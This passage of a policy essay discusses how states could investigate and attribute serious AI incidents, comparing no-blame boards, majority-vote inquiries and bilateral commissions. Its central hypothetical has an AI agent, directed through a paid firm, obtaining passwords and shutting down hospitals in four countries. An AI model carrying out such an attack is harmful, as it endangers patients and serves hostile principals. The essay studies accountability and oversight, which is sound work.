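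The signatories support rapid alerts about serious incidents, a shared way of classifying them, and confidential channels for whistleblowers. They recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. But somebody would have to establish the facts before a court could apply such a law, and the signatories promise only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

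Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres called for a framework on AI risks that would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). In July, he had told delegates that safety would spread when countries agreed on how to "assign responsibility" (UNRIC, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*), but he did not say who would assign it.

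The day after the summit, Guterres told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of other trusted technologies, such as aviation and nuclear energy (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). These two models are awkward to combine because air accident investigators avoid blame, while the IAEA's Board votes on it. Whoever negotiates the framework will have to choose one approach or find a way to use both, without help from Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December.

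None of these proposals creates a body to investigate an AI incident or say who caused it. "Independent oversight" or a "cooperation mechanism" could grow to include investigation, but governments have not agreed to either.

### The hospitals, three ways

Suppose State A and State C are the two leading AI powers and both have permanent seats on the Security Council. The agent has just shut down the hospitals in four countries.

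A **no-blame board** would have to settle which country leads, because aviation rules assume that an aircraft crashes in one place. The four countries choose the one with the most deaths. State A sends a representative because the developer is based there, and State B sends one because the operator is. The company in State A hands over the account's logs, partly because the rules protect its engineers' statements and partly because it wants to know whether other customers' agents could do the same thing. Within a month, the board explains how the agent obtained the passwords it used, and hospitals around the world change their passwords.

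The board can tell the families how their relatives died, but not who was responsible. The firm in State B says a technician gave the agent a badly worded instruction. To check this, the board would need the firm's messages and bank records, which State B declines to seize for a safety inquiry. Even if a record of State C's payment turned up, it would be of little use to the board, whose only job is to prevent another attack.

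The United States has tried a similar board for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began studying major incidents in 2022. It had no power to demand evidence or punish anyone. In 2024 it sharply criticised Microsoft for failures that had let Chinese hackers read American officials' email. The American government dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were studying Chinese intrusions into telephone companies. An international board would need a legal basis that no single government could take away.

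To set up a **majority-vote team**, the four governments seek votes in the General Assembly, where State C has no veto. Important decisions there need two-thirds of the states voting yes or no, so if 120 states do, the four need 80 votes in favor. They get them, but the investigation could still be slow. The OPCW's attribution team published its first report almost two years after the vote that created it. If the hospital inquiry moves at that speed, the developer's logs will have expired long before investigators ask for them.

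Suppose someone did save the logs. State A willingly helps because it wants to see State C blamed. State B hands over the firm's accounts under pressure from its neighbours. The team finds reasonable grounds to believe that an officer of State C paid the firm and named the four hospitals. State C never lets the team in. It calls the vote unlawful, points out that its main rival supplied much of the evidence, and vetoes sanctions.

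This inquiry gets furthest only because State A, which held the logs, was the suspect's rival. If the evidence had pointed to State A's own intelligence service, State A would have had a strong reason to withhold the logs, and the inquiry might have stalled before identifying the model.

A **joint commission** of State A and State C could act fastest. Engineers on both sides could be talking within hours, and the company in State A could close the account that night. Neither government would have to admit anything. If State C's officer acted without permission, his superiors could stop the operation quietly, which may help the next hospital more than a report would.

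The commission stalls as soon as someone mentions the payment, because State C's delegates would have to agree to investigate their own intelligence service. The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem with the Standing Consultative Commission, which they set up in 1972 to privately discuss compliance with their arms control treaties. When the United States complained in 1983 about a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, Soviet officials insisted it was for tracking objects in space. They did not admit until 1989 that it broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

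Secrecy causes another problem because neither State B nor the countries with the hospitals have a seat on the commission. The two powers might find it convenient to agree that the firm had acted alone, and nobody else would have the records to contradict them. A neutral chair would help, as would giving the victims' governments a right to see the evidence, but either power could refuse both. The existing channel between Washington and Beijing is much more modest than this commission, and the two governments have announced no joint investigators.

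### The case against building one

A sceptic could argue from these three cases that an international investigator is not worth creating, because it might deal only with countries too weak to refuse. The United States and China have Security Council vetoes, and their companies hold most of the evidence. Guterres warned that two countries and a limited number of companies have the capacity to turn AI into weapons.

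I would not rest the sceptic's case on the veto, which did not stop the General Assembly from creating the IIIM.

Getting evidence would be harder, though countries that buy AI have some leverage. In Barbados, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said a government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency as "a condition of the sale", and President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should accept the Paris Call's principles before they get access to markets, allAfrica reports. Buyers could also require a developer to keep its logs and give them to investigators after a grave incident. That requirement would not cover a model that an intelligence service runs on its own servers.

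Another objection is that there is no AI treaty for anyone to breach. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, was not intended to produce one, GDN Online reported. This rules out the breach-finding agency for now, because a board cannot vote that a state broke a rule it never accepted. The objection is much weaker against the other designs. A no-blame board doesn't need a breach, and a state that kills patients in foreign hospitals may violate older rules, such as the ban on using force, whatever tool it used. The Secretary-General's Mechanism likewise relies on a 1925 protocol and customary law, not on the Biological Weapons Convention.

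Public blame might also make a crisis worse. If investigators announced that State C had killed people in four countries, some governments might feel obliged to retaliate immediately, even if the finding was cautious. But governments also blame one another without investigators. Three of them bombed Syria a week after the Douma attack, before inspectors had reached the site. An inquiry gives leaders a respectable reason to wait, and it can also clear the accused. In 1992, Azerbaijan claimed that Armenia had used chemical weapons. Armenia asked for a UN investigation, and the experts found no evidence for the claim.

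Finally, national attribution may be enough for governments that only want to justify their own sanctions. Those with strong intelligence services already attribute cyberattacks, alone or with allies, and can do it faster than a new international team. But the four countries with the hospitals may be unable to check what State A tells them, and State A has a company to protect. Many governments also remember 2003, when the United States went to war over Iraqi weapons programmes that UN and IAEA inspectors had not found. According to Guterres, 111 of the countries at the July dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. They are unlikely to have their own experts to judge a rival's accusation.

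### Separate safety and responsibility

Some of these difficulties come from asking one body both to find out what went wrong and to determine who was responsible. Engineers will talk more freely to investigators who only want to fix the fault, but the victims' governments also want to know who did it. After MH17, separate Dutch-led teams did the two jobs, and an AI agreement could also set up two teams. An archive like the IIIM would secure the evidence first. The safety investigators could start immediately and publish warnings within weeks, while the attribution team could take as long as it needed.

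The two teams would need a rule about what they share:

| Evidence | Safety investigators | Attribution team |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, copies of servers and hashes of the model | Yes | Yes |
| Payments and private messages | Only if they help to explain the failure | Yes |
| What engineers told the safety investigators | Yes | No, unless a judge orders it |

In the hospital case, this would let the company in State A explain a weakness in its model without giving its engineers' statements to State C's lawyers. The attribution team could still question those engineers itself.

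Separating the safety investigation from the one that assigns responsibility has drawbacks. Few people can examine an advanced model, and the two teams would compete for them. A suspected government would also have reason to distrust the safety investigation, as the cases over MH17 showed. And when the harm was deliberate, the safety investigators may have little to recommend beyond basic security measures, because the main cause was somebody's decision to attack.

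The rule would also need an exception for ongoing danger. If an engineer tells the safety investigators that the agent has a list of more hospitals, the investigators should warn those hospitals that night, even if the warning reveals who told them.
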